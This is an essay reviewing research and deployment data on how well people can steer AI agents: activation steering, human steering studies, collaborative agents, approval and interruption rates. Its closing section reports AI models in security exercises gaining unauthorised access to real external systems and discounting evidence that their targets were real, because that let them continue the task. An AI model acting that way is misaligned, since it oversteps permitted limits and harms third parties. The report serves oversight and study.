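People usually steer language models by writing instructions in the prompt. Activation steering instead changes the network's internal activity while it runs. In the simplest version, a researcher records the activity h on examples with and without some behaviour and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction v. The researcher then replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Boddy and Joseph's proposed "agency sliders" would need an intervention of this general kind.

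*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with several activation methods on three small models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. One test required replies in a given format, such as all lowercase, without commas, or ending with a fixed sentence. In another, the model had to choose whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline because no tool fitted. A scripted user then supplied the missing information, and the model had to continue. The longest test had 600 conversations in which each tool call changed a simulated environment. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

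| Test | No steering | Prompting | Best activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the requested format | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| Right initial decision about tools | 32.0% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| Right decision and successful follow-up | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| Multi-turn conversation completed correctly | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

The two middle rows show why a test shouldn't stop after one reply. The activation method with the best initial decisions succeeded in 42.0% of cases on that measure, but in only 16.3% when the follow-up also counted. In the last row, activation steering's lead of one percentage point amounts to six conversations out of 600. About nine in ten conversations failed whatever the researchers did, so this test probably measures the limits of such a small model more than how well people can steer it.

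Activation steering performed worst when the model had to produce exact wording. None of the activation methods got a model to end with the required sentence, while prompting usually did. Activation steering could also damage other abilities. One method shortened the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B by 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt shortened it by 30%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

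Two of the benchmark's five areas, solving mathematics problems and recognising unsafe commands, test ability more than obedience. A method that produces more correct answers may be useful without giving people more control over what the model does.

### Coarse and fine requests

Activation steering works better when the request is broad. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) specifies each target at three levels of detail. For a personality that values autonomy, the broadest request is to express autonomy, the next is to do so by presenting decisions as the model's own, and the most specific is to use the word "self-authored". A language model rated how well each reply matched the target, from 0 to 4. The table gives average ratings for personality targets with Google's Gemma 2 9B.

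| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.57 | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Average difference in activity (DiffMean) | 3.16 | 3.17 | 0.05 |
| Direction trained on pairs of replies (RePS) | 3.15 | 3.63 | 2.34 |

At the two coarser levels, both activation methods shown here beat the prompt. At the finest level, the simpler method was no better than leaving the model unsteered. Something similar may be true of agents. An internal adjustment might make an agent generally more cautious, but a rule such as "retreat below half health" would probably have to be written in words or code.

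Xu and colleagues also rated how fluent each reply was and how well it answered the question. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which one low rating pulls down sharply. Ratings of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 3 / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1) = 2. Stronger steering usually brought replies closer to the target at first, but beyond a certain point it made them less fluent and less relevant.

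Other work confirms that these side effects are common. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found no activation method with a better trade-off between effect and side effects than prompting on either of two models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one way of making Llama 3.3 70B more honest lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 points, but the same method largely preserved the model's abilities when used to make it more compassionate. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others. The effects were often asymmetric. For example, strengthening behaviour A might also strengthen B, while strengthening B weakened A. They were also predictable enough to warn a designer before steering.

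### Why examples of success may not steer an agent

Activation steering can also have little effect on agents that choose actions one after another. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to cross a grid by either of two routes. Without steering, the network took the upper route 43% of the time. Three existing steering methods, each set to favour that route, produced rates between 41% and 49%.

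They failed because, at the fork, the network receives the same input whichever route the agent is about to take. Its internal activity there is therefore identical, and the difference between the two sets of examples is zero. The activity differs only once the agent is on one route or the other, so a direction calculated from those later steps represents being on the upper route, not the decision to take it.

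The researchers' own method gives credit to actions instead:

v = average of (Gₜ − b) · ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ) is the change in internal activity that would make the chosen action aₜ more likely when the agent observes oₜ. Gₜ is the reward that followed under the new preference, and b is a typical reward for comparison. Actions that led to the preferred route therefore shift v towards making those actions more likely. With this direction added, the agent took the upper route 82% of the time when asked to, and the lower route 83% of the time when asked to. This would be a steer range of about +0.65 on Cercola and colleagues' measure. Journeys became only slightly longer.

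One demonstration of each route was enough to get almost the same result, so a person could steer such an agent by showing it two examples. But the grid is tiny, and only one of the agent's decisions mattered. In NetHack, someone who wanted a less aggressive hero would have to change a choice that comes up thousands of times in different situations.

### Making one agent responsible

When agents share a job, the result depends partly on what each agent treats as its responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that teams of language-model agents acted less safely than a single agent, largely because responsibility was spread among the team members. After the researchers accounted for whether the agents tested for problems, discovered them and fixed them, the remaining difference between teams and single agents was not statistically significant.

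Naming one agent as the safety lead restored much of this checking and raised the safety score by an estimated 26 percentage points. Only about 6 points of that gain remained after the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and fixing, so roughly three quarters of it came from improvements in those three behaviours. Publishing a safety specification helped modestly, apparently by making agents choose more cautious options in their own parts of the work rather than by getting them to check more. Doing both was the most reliable approach.

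This is a large effect for a designer to get from very little writing. It also shows that instructions with the same purpose can work through different behaviour, which a single safety score would hide. But the experiment measured only an improvement that nearly everybody would approve of, so we can't conclude from it that a team would respond as well to a designer who wanted something less obviously desirable, such as a rough draft by noon with the known faults left in.

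### What the scores leave out

A full measure of controllability would cover what range of requests a system can follow, how closely it follows them, what side effects result, how consistent it is when people reword a request, and how much effort steering it takes. The main benchmarks cover these very unevenly.

| Study | Range | Fidelity | Side effects | Rewording | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
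| Gao and colleagues | Seven constraints, and sequences of instructions | Mostly pass or fail | Quality of movement | Mostly removed before the test | Not measured |
| Cercola and colleagues | Usually two alternatives | Commanded-mode rate and steer range | Grasp rate | Hardly tested | Not measured |
| Cai and colleagues | Five areas | Success rates | Lost accuracy | An aim, but not in the main results | Not measured |
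| Xu and colleagues | 72 main targets at three levels of detail | Ratings from 0 to 4 | Fluency and relevance | Not measured | Not measured |

All four benchmarks measure fidelity in some form, but often crudely. In RoboSteer, a request to move faster counts as fulfilled if the movement is a fiftieth of a second shorter. None of the four estimates how much of the possible range a system can reach, as GenCtrl does for language models. Their designers chose the requests, most of which are sensible. RoboSteer includes requests for a walking robot to keep its arms still and for a waving robot to keep its legs still, which are easier than the reverse.

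The benchmarks treat side effects mainly as a loss of quality or ability, so they would catch a robot that stumbles but not one that moves well while doing something nobody asked for. This approach can also penalise a robot for following instructions. RoboSteer compares movements with references that people performed without the added constraint, so a robot that correctly makes a larger gesture moves away from the reference and may lose points for quality. A combined score is therefore a poor test of the authority argument.

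Consistency has received the least attention. In RoboSteer, a small language model rewrites most instructions as short commands before the movement models receive them. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but removes the differences in wording that a user would introduce. Some failures may also come from the rewriting rather than the movement models.

None of the scores include the effort each method takes, although counting it would change some of the conclusions. Cai and colleagues needed 8,100 pairs of example replies to calculate directions for the tool-use tests, while the prompt needed only a written instruction. Counting that work would widen prompting's lead. Steering with a plan latent requires someone to label the alternatives and train a classifier, while a person might give the two demonstrations in Poupart and colleagues' grid in a minute.

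It is also hard to tell how much of a low score is due to poor steerability. When a humanoid fails to keep its arms still, the cause may be a producibility gap or a steerability gap. RoboSteer's references show only that the robot's body can make the original movements. The approach Vafa and colleagues used for pictures would help distinguish the two gaps. An experimenter could collect movements the model has already produced, pick those in which the arms happen to stay still, then try to get the same movements by asking for them.

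## Studies with human participants

Vafa and colleagues used this approach to test how well people could steer models they had not built. They had ten image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, produce pictures from randomly chosen captions. Each participant saw one of these pictures and had five attempts at writing a prompt that would make the same model reproduce it, seeing the result after each one. In total, 277 people worked on 554 pictures, and a separate group judged how closely the results matched the originals.

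If the judges had wanted the original picture, they would have been dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with only 10%. Practice didn't help much. The fifth picture was closer to the target than the first in 62% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

These failures are steerability gaps, and bad descriptions can't explain all of them. In 54% of cases, judges thought a participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model drew from it.

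Participants' best attempts did score 23% higher than their first on average, on an automatic measure of similarity to the target. To see how much of this came from learning, Vafa and colleagues gave a language model each participant's first prompt and asked for variations, without showing it the target or any of the results. With as many attempts as the participants had, the model achieved 52% of their improvement, and with 20 attempts it achieved 87%. So a good part of the participants' improvement may have come from having several tries rather than from learning.

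A smaller study with text gave similar results. Participants tried to make a language model exactly reproduce its earlier rewrite of a news headline, and judges were very satisfied with 17% of the results. However, the rules banned any word that appeared only in the target headline, so that participants couldn't dictate it. People can do that outside the study, so it probably overstates how hard text is to steer. The models in both studies date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may follow prompts much better.

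### Choosing instead of describing

Vafa and colleagues then tried a different steering method, in which people wrote one prompt and then, over several rounds, chose between two variations of the resulting picture or kept what they had. In one version, the variations were random. In another, a policy trained by reinforcement learning set the size of the changes based on the round and whether the person had just accepted a suggestion. The researchers compared both versions with ordinary prompt rewriting in a study of 500 people, using an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

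| Method | Last picture closer than first, ordinary pictures | Last picture closer than first, tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 55% | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 62% | 67% |
| Choosing among variations from the trained policy | 74% | 71% |

With the trained policy, similarity improved on average more than twice as much as when people rewrote prompts. The same similarity program supplied the reward for training the policy and scored the results, which may exaggerate this method's advantage. But random variations, which involved no such training, also beat rewriting. People could apparently recognise a better picture more easily than they could explain how to get one.

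### The same test for an agent

We can infer little about agents from the percentages for pictures, but the finding about repeated attempts matters a great deal. Generating twenty more pictures takes almost no time or compute, whereas a designer using Motif has the resources for only a few training runs. If much of people's success comes from trying again, they will have less success with agents.

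Choosing among suggestions may also work less well. A person can compare two pictures at a glance, but not two games of NetHack that each last thousands of turns. Short clips would help with behavior that is visible throughout, such as how a robot walks, but they could easily miss how a hero behaves in a shop.

Luck affects every game, so the target in a version of the experiment for agents should be a pattern of behavior across many games.

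1. The experimenter draws a description at random from a varied collection, such as "explore every level fully and avoid fights", gives it to the system, and records 40 games by the resulting agent.
2. A participant sees clips and summary counts from 20 of those games, but not the description, and writes instructions to reproduce the behaviour. There are five attempts, each followed by a new batch of games.
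3. Judges who don't know where the games came from rate how different the participant's batch is from the 20 target games. They also compare the target games with the other 20 games by the same agent.

The second comparison measures how different two batches look through luck alone. If D is the average rated difference, then

steerability gap ≈ D(target games, participant's games) − D(target games, other games by the same agent)

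If the judges rate the first difference as 6 out of 10 and the second as 2, the estimated gap is 4. Blind rewriting of the participant's first instruction would again show how much of any progress came from extra attempts.

A system that ignores descriptions altogether would score perfectly on this test, so the experimenter must also report how much the targets differ from one another.

*MaestroMotif* would suit such a test of users' control, but testing designers' control would mean training new skills for every attempt.

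*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) comes fairly close to this design. Twelve people watched the path of a simulated robot arm next to a goal path and typed corrections. In one task, the robot had to carry a full cup of coffee while keeping away from electronics. A system called FLEX uses a language model to edit the list of features that guide the robot. If someone mentions a laptop, FLEX can add the distance to the laptop, broaden this to all electronics, and drop objects that don't matter. People made five corrections in each task, and the objects on the table changed between corrections.

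Participants rated FLEX higher than a system that could only add items to the list, both for understanding their intent and for avoiding unintended consequences. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations, and the robot learned the intended preference. The corrections established what mattered, but the robot learned how much it mattered from the demonstrations, because FLEX can't get that from words. If someone asked the robot to stay even further away from the laptop, FLEX would infer only that the laptop matters.

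The researchers based the goal paths on preferences they had defined rather than on the robot's own earlier behaviour, so the study can't fully separate a steerability gap from a producibility gap. Nearly everybody also shares those preferences, such as keeping coffee away from a laptop. The paper acknowledges that FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The authority argument depends on these less common preferences, because an agent that guesses what most people want would keep coffee off a laptop without instructions.

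### A partner with switches

People can also steer an agent without using words. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) gave people simple controls over a partner trained by reinforcement learning. Their system contains no language model, so it can serve as a baseline for language interfaces. A couple of switches would be a better choice than typed instructions that give people no more control.

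Their method, Behavior Shaping, adds adjustable rewards to the ordinary one:

r′ₜ = Rₜ + Σₖ ψₖ(sₜ, aₜ | ωₖ)

Rₜ is the reward from the game at time t. Each ψₖ is an extra reward for one behaviour, and the weight ωₖ sets its size. With a weight of 1, the agent earns an extra point whenever it does the behaviour, and with a weight of −1 it loses a point. At the start of every training game, the program draws new weights at random and feeds them into the agent's neural network, so a single network learns to act under many combinations of weights. After training, a person can change the agent's behaviour immediately by changing the weights. Matthews and colleagues' NetHack agent set such weights for itself.

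McDonald and Gonzalez tested this in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two chefs share a kitchen. The chefs put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it, and both score a point for each delivery. The adjustable rewards were for putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it.

The first experiment tested whether the method produced a competent partner. People saw no controls, and the researchers set every weight to zero. Each of 59 people played pairs of short rounds in five kitchens, one round with the Behavior Shaping partner and one with a standard partner that had learned by playing with copies of itself. Teams with the Behavior Shaping partner delivered more soup in four of the five kitchens, and most people preferred that partner in the same four. It probably did better because random weights during training had exposed it to many styles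 of teammate. In the fifth kitchen, only one of the chefs could do any of the three behaviours, so varying the weights added little useful variety.

In the second experiment, 116 people played with partners that all used the same trained network. For some rounds, people could control their partner by setting two switches, one for onions and one for plating and delivering, to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage". For other rounds, they could see the partner's settings but not change them, or could not see them at all. After nine rounds in a kitchen, they chose which kind of partner to have for a tenth.

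Most participants chose the partner they could control. Participants also rated it as more effective and enjoyable than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in score. On a 21-step scale, its ratings were about 1.6 points higher for effectiveness and 1.4 points higher for enjoyment than those of the partner with hidden settings, and 0.9 and 0.8 points higher than those of the partner with visible but fixed settings. It did not differ significantly from the partner with visible but fixed settings in how predictable people found it, which suggests that seeing the settings makes a partner predictable and that being able to change them has some further value. People liked a partner less when it seemed to ignore its settings, especially when they had chosen those settings themselves.

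People often chose settings that didn't maximise their score, although they earned a bonus for every dish. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some indication that people value a predictable partner over a higher score. But people had played only three rounds with the controls in each kitchen, and there were nine possible combinations, so some people may not have found the best one. To tell a preference from a mistake, the researchers could have shown people the average score for each combination before they chose.

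The ratings at equal scores best support the case for controllability, because they show that people want control for reasons other than performance. They don't show how much control people had. Obedience was measured by participants' impressions of whether the partner had followed its settings. Counting onions under opposite settings would have been more informative.

Like the plan latents for robot arms, switches offer only the choices that someone has prepared, and neither covers a partner who stays out of the narrow corridor. But a switch takes a second to use, needs no explanation and leaves no room to misinterpret what someone meant. A language model could also translate a sentence into weights and show them to the person before the round begins.

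### Working alongside an agent

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) studied people who steer an agent while it works. A person and a language-model agent shared a workspace where both could edit documents, run searches or send messages. The tasks were planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing the related-work section of a research paper. The researchers compared the results with those of agents that worked alone from the initial request.

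In the first experiments, a language model played the person's part and each session was limited to 30 steps. Teams often failed to finish within that limit, but the results they did deliver were mostly better. The figures are for travel plans, using the best version of the collaborative agent.

| Model and way of working | Plans delivered | Average quality of delivered plans | Average quality if a missing plan counts as 0 |
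|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o with a simulated person | 73.5% | 0.667 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 99.0% | 0.577 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simulated person | 94.1% | 0.682 | 0.64 |

The last column is calculated here from the other two. It shows that missed deadlines cancelled out the better quality for GPT-4o but not for Claude. Quality scores for delivered plans alone can also mislead, because the undelivered plans may have been the difficult ones.

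Unfinished work was no longer a problem with real people, who made sure the task got done. Every team delivered a result in 150 sessions with 99 people and GPT-4o. Users preferred the team's result to the lone agent's in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work.

Real people made a clear difference, though part of it may have come from the information they supplied rather than their control over the agent. The lone agent received one short request, while the collaborating agent could ask which cities someone wanted to visit. An agent working alone from a detailed brief might have closed some of the gap. That comparison would help in choosing between describing an agent's behaviour in advance and steering it along the way. People may also have favoured results they had helped to produce.

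People with strong views had to work hard to steer the agent. Participants were least satisfied with the collaboration on related work, rating it 3.06 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for data analysis. Many of those working on related work were experts who knew how they wanted to organise the papers, and they had to guide the agent step by step. Communication failures, such as the agent not telling the person what it was doing, occurred in 65% of all sessions with real people. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by ignoring earlier feedback. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

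People sent messages and also changed the shared work directly, with direct changes making up between 21% and 32% of their actions. In a follow-up with professional travel planners and data analysts, 70% preferred being able to act at any time over taking turns with the agent.

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what people do when they can step in. They built an agent for the design program Figma that works step by step on the designer's own canvas. In a first study, ten designers began wanting to edit the agent's work before it had finished, but the agent couldn't tell their changes from its own and sometimes undid them. The researchers then built a second version, CLEO, which tracks who changed what and decides whether a person's edit is feedback on its plan or separate work that it should leave alone.

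Ten designers used CLEO for two tasks and later explained their choices while watching recordings. They worked on the design at the same time as the agent in 31.8% of the 214 turns, gave it spoken instructions or a new task while it was working in 28.5%, and stopped it in 8.9%. In nearly a third of turns, they left it to work alone. Designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do tended to watch it closely first, even when they saw something they disliked.

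Seven of the ten participants found it easier to make fine adjustments themselves, such as moving a button slightly to the left, than to describe them. The agent's unfinished work also sometimes gave them new ideas. This complicates any measure of controllability that starts from a fixed intention, including those proposed earlier for agents. If people discover what they want by watching the agent work, it can serve them well without matching their first description.

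The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether working alongside the agent led to better designs. Its findings also depend on a canvas where every step is visible and easy to undo. In a game, a person can't undo a hero's death, and a designer can't tell from watching one bad move how to change the policy that made it. A robot that people can guide by hand would be closer to the Figma case.

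### When the model decides whom to involve

As models improve, they may turn to people less often, which doesn't necessarily mean that they ignore people. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Who Takes the Lead?* using a small maze with two figures, one for the model and one for a person. The team wins when either figure reaches the exit. At each turn, the model decides whether to move its own figure or let the person move, with or without a suggested direction. The person can ignore the suggestion. The researchers varied the starting positions to control which figure had the shorter route.

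| Model | First move given to the person when the model is closer | When both are equally close | When the person is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The first three models solved nearly every maze when they played alone, while Command R solved 22%. Command R involved the person in about 43% of first moves overall, compared with 28% for GPT 5.6 Sol, but its choices hardly depended on who was better placed. A high rate of human involvement can therefore be a sign of a weak model rather than of respect for the person's role.

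The participants were four of the paper's own authors, so the results describe the models, not how people in general would respond. The person also had no say in who moved, and both sides wanted the same thing. In terms of Zou and colleagues' formula for human-agent systems, the experiment tests whether a model involves a person when this raises the chance of success, but not what happens if the person wants to take a longer route. No model ever gave up the first move without suggesting a direction, which is harmless when both sides share a goal but could become a nuisance when they don't.

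### People without expertise as designers

The most direct test of whether language models let ordinary people design agents is to have some of them describe the agent they want, see what they get, and say whether it matches. Few studies come close to this. One of the better examples is still Kwon and colleagues' pilot study, in which ten outsiders chose a negotiating style.

Participants more often judge agents that researchers have specified, as the students in the Eureka study did. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write separate rewards for choosing subtasks and for carrying them out. Unlike an ordinary reward for the current step, the reward for choosing could depend on the previous subtask. Thirty non-experts watched videos and rated how well each agent followed a written specification. When the specification was to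 deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, agents with the separate rewards averaged 4.76 out of 5, and agents with an ordinary reward averaged 2.42. When it was to chop vegetables in a preferred order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

These ratings are good evidence of fidelity, because people judged whether an agent had done the job in the specified way. The videos showed only agents that had completed the task, so a difference in basic competence can't explain the gap. But the researchers wrote the specifications, with one part for each level of the reward, so the study doesn't show whether someone who knew nothing about rewards could write a specification that worked as well.

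Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, also used people as judges. Their system improves the reward using a video model's criticisms of the trained robots. People preferred the results to those of other systems in 51% to 63% of comparisons, barely better than chance at the lower end. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against agents that used a language model for planning. Nine of them found these agents the most human-like of three types, but the participants had no opportunity to say how the agents should play.

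Two projects from August 2026 do have people write the instructions. *SkillComposer* (2026) is a system for programming robots in ordinary language. In its user study, novices write as many prompts as they like, and the researchers record success, time, the number of prompts, and how well participants think the robot's skills fit the task. Recording effort is an improvement on most of this literature. However, the system is compared with a standard coding model, so participants use a language model in both conditions. The study therefore can't estimate how much control a language model adds.

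*IF:CARGO* (Hsu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle game in which players write if-then rules for robots. A language model translates each rule into a small set of fixed commands, which the game carries out exactly. Players generally understood that the model was only translating, and they could revise their plans when something went wrong. They had more trouble with repeating commands, coordinating several robots and deciding which rule should take priority. A policy over skills also requires deciding priorities, so people may find it easier to describe a single skill than to say how skills should fit together. However, the players were trying to solve puzzles set by the game, not to produce behaviour of their own choosing.

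*RoboCritics* (2026) points out that most work on programming robots with language models tests benchmark performance or the correctness of plans, and doesn't address how to check programs while end users are writing them. Someone who can't read the code needs another way to find out what the robot has misunderstood. The robot could explain which aspect of the task it is unsure about before asking for a demonstration, as *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes.

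Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, reviewed 42 papers on game characters that use language models. Only five offered non-expert designers a tool for shaping a character without technical work, even though writers and level designers already invent characters for a living. Thirty-eight relied on prompt templates. Most user studies were small, typically with 25 to 30 people, often students at one university. Sixteen papers did not compare their system with anything.

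One project in the review found that short descriptions of a character's personality couldn't cover every situation and that GPT filled the gaps with violence nobody had asked for. A designer would notice this only by playing through those situations. None of these studies compares how much control non-experts gain over an agent with and without a language model when they spend the same number of hours.

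## What the use of deployed agents shows

Companies that run agents can observe how people steer them in everyday work, and some publish the results. Most of this evidence concerns programming. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), nearly half of the actions that agents take through the company's public interface are for software engineering. Most of the people observed are users rather than designers, so their sessions provide little evidence of how well a person could design an agent from scratch. But they had their own goals, which participants in experiments often lack.

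### What people decide and what they leave open

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, the agent took around ten actions in response to each prompt.

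This is roughly the division of labour that the authority argument requires, but counting decisions doesn't show how much each one mattered. Someone may decide that a program must keep customer data private, and the agent may then choose to store the data somewhere insecure.

People who knew their subject got more out of each instruction. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. After adjustment for the kind and value of the work, novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, and people at intermediate level or above in 28% to 33%. Profession mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded by this measure in 34%, and everyone else in 29%.

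Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. This offers some support for the idea that people can direct technical work by describing it. However, the expertise and success ratings came from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than the reverse, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

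Some users also rely on skill files. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The agent used at least one skill file in 28% of the Claude Code sessions. This figure doesn't show whether the agent followed the files, or whether they helped. Controlled tests have found that skill files can help, make no difference or do harm.

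### How much agents finish without help

OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks for the company's researchers without human intervention. The figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
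|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could account for a good part of the rise. If a researcher gave agents only those two types of work, in equal amounts, the overall success rate would be 52%. If the researcher then learned from experience and made monitoring 80% of the work, the rate would rise to 68%, even though the agents were no better at either type. This is a real gain for the researcher, since knowing what to delegate is part of using an agent well, but it isn't evidence that the agent follows instructions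 more closely.

Like MaestroMotif's success rates, these completion rates measure ability and obedience together. According to an earlier report that OpenAI published under the same title in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention. The report leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well include those where it was hardest to say what the researcher had wanted.

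Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led". Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

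People at both companies therefore still supervise the agents, and at OpenAI they still seem to supply most of the direction. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### When people step in

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the approval rate at 93%. Nobody can tell from that rate how many approvals were carefully considered. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a careful reviewer and a person who approved requests without reading them would produce nearly the same record.

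Many users turn off the agent's requests for approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work that follows one prompt), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble.

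That is plausible, but the same numbers fit other explanations. If we ignore interruptions that have nothing to do with mistakes, then

interruption rate = share of turns that go wrong × share of those in which the person notices and steps in

The interruption rate depends on both how often the agent goes wrong and how often the user notices. It would be 5% if the agent went wrong in 10% of turns and the user caught half of the mistakes, or if the agent went wrong in 5% of turns and the user caught them all. The rise from 5% to 9% could mean that experienced users notice more or that they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who found the agent hard to control may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would leave them out of the experienced group.

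A falling intervention rate is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The drop might reflect good control, misplaced trust or inattention. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes inattention less likely. But Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded, and the intervention count covers all sessions, not only the hard ones.

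People often interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone.

Baumann and colleagues also counted milder objections. In their Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but responded to about 46% with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Even so, a language model gave 87.5% of all sessions in the collection at least 50 out of 100 for success. People usually seem to get roughly what they want, after a good deal of steering. We would need separate counts of failure reports and corrections to tell how much of that steering made up for misunderstood requests and how much for weak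 programming.

The two sources differ on how often the agent asks for guidance. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The developers in SWE-chat are a self-selected group of early adopters, and many of their sessions are more recent than Anthropic's, so both findings may be right for the people they describe.

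The share of agent-written code that people keep is another indirect measure of their control. In SWE-chat, only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in the developers' saved versions. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the saved code, which is known as vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could reflect better work or less scrutiny. A security scan gives some reason to suspect less scrutiny. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. Users who kept a vulnerability had probably not seen it.

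These comparisons have no proper control group, because people chose how to work and may have chosen vibe coding for different kinds of project. The records also don't show what the same people would have achieved in the same hours without a language model, so nobody can calculate added controllability from them.

### An instruction built on a false premise

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic investigated four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access.

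Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models had believed the instructions and mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September the company had concluded that this was too generous, because the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, in ways that favoured continuing the task.

The clearest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which investigators restarted from various points in the record while editing what it could see. Stronger signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

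So a false statement in an instruction can keep influencing an agent long after the agent has good reason to doubt it, at least when the statement gives it a reason to continue. *Language-Guided World Models* showed the benefits of an agent learning about its surroundings from what people write, but those benefits depend on the text being correct or on the agent recognizing when it is wrong.

The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to enter. The people who wrote them may have thought this unnecessary in a closed simulation, in which case a single mistaken belief about the setting removed the only limit. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less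 often. Designers would therefore do well to state what an agent may do separately from what they believe about its surroundings, so that the limit still holds if the belief is false.

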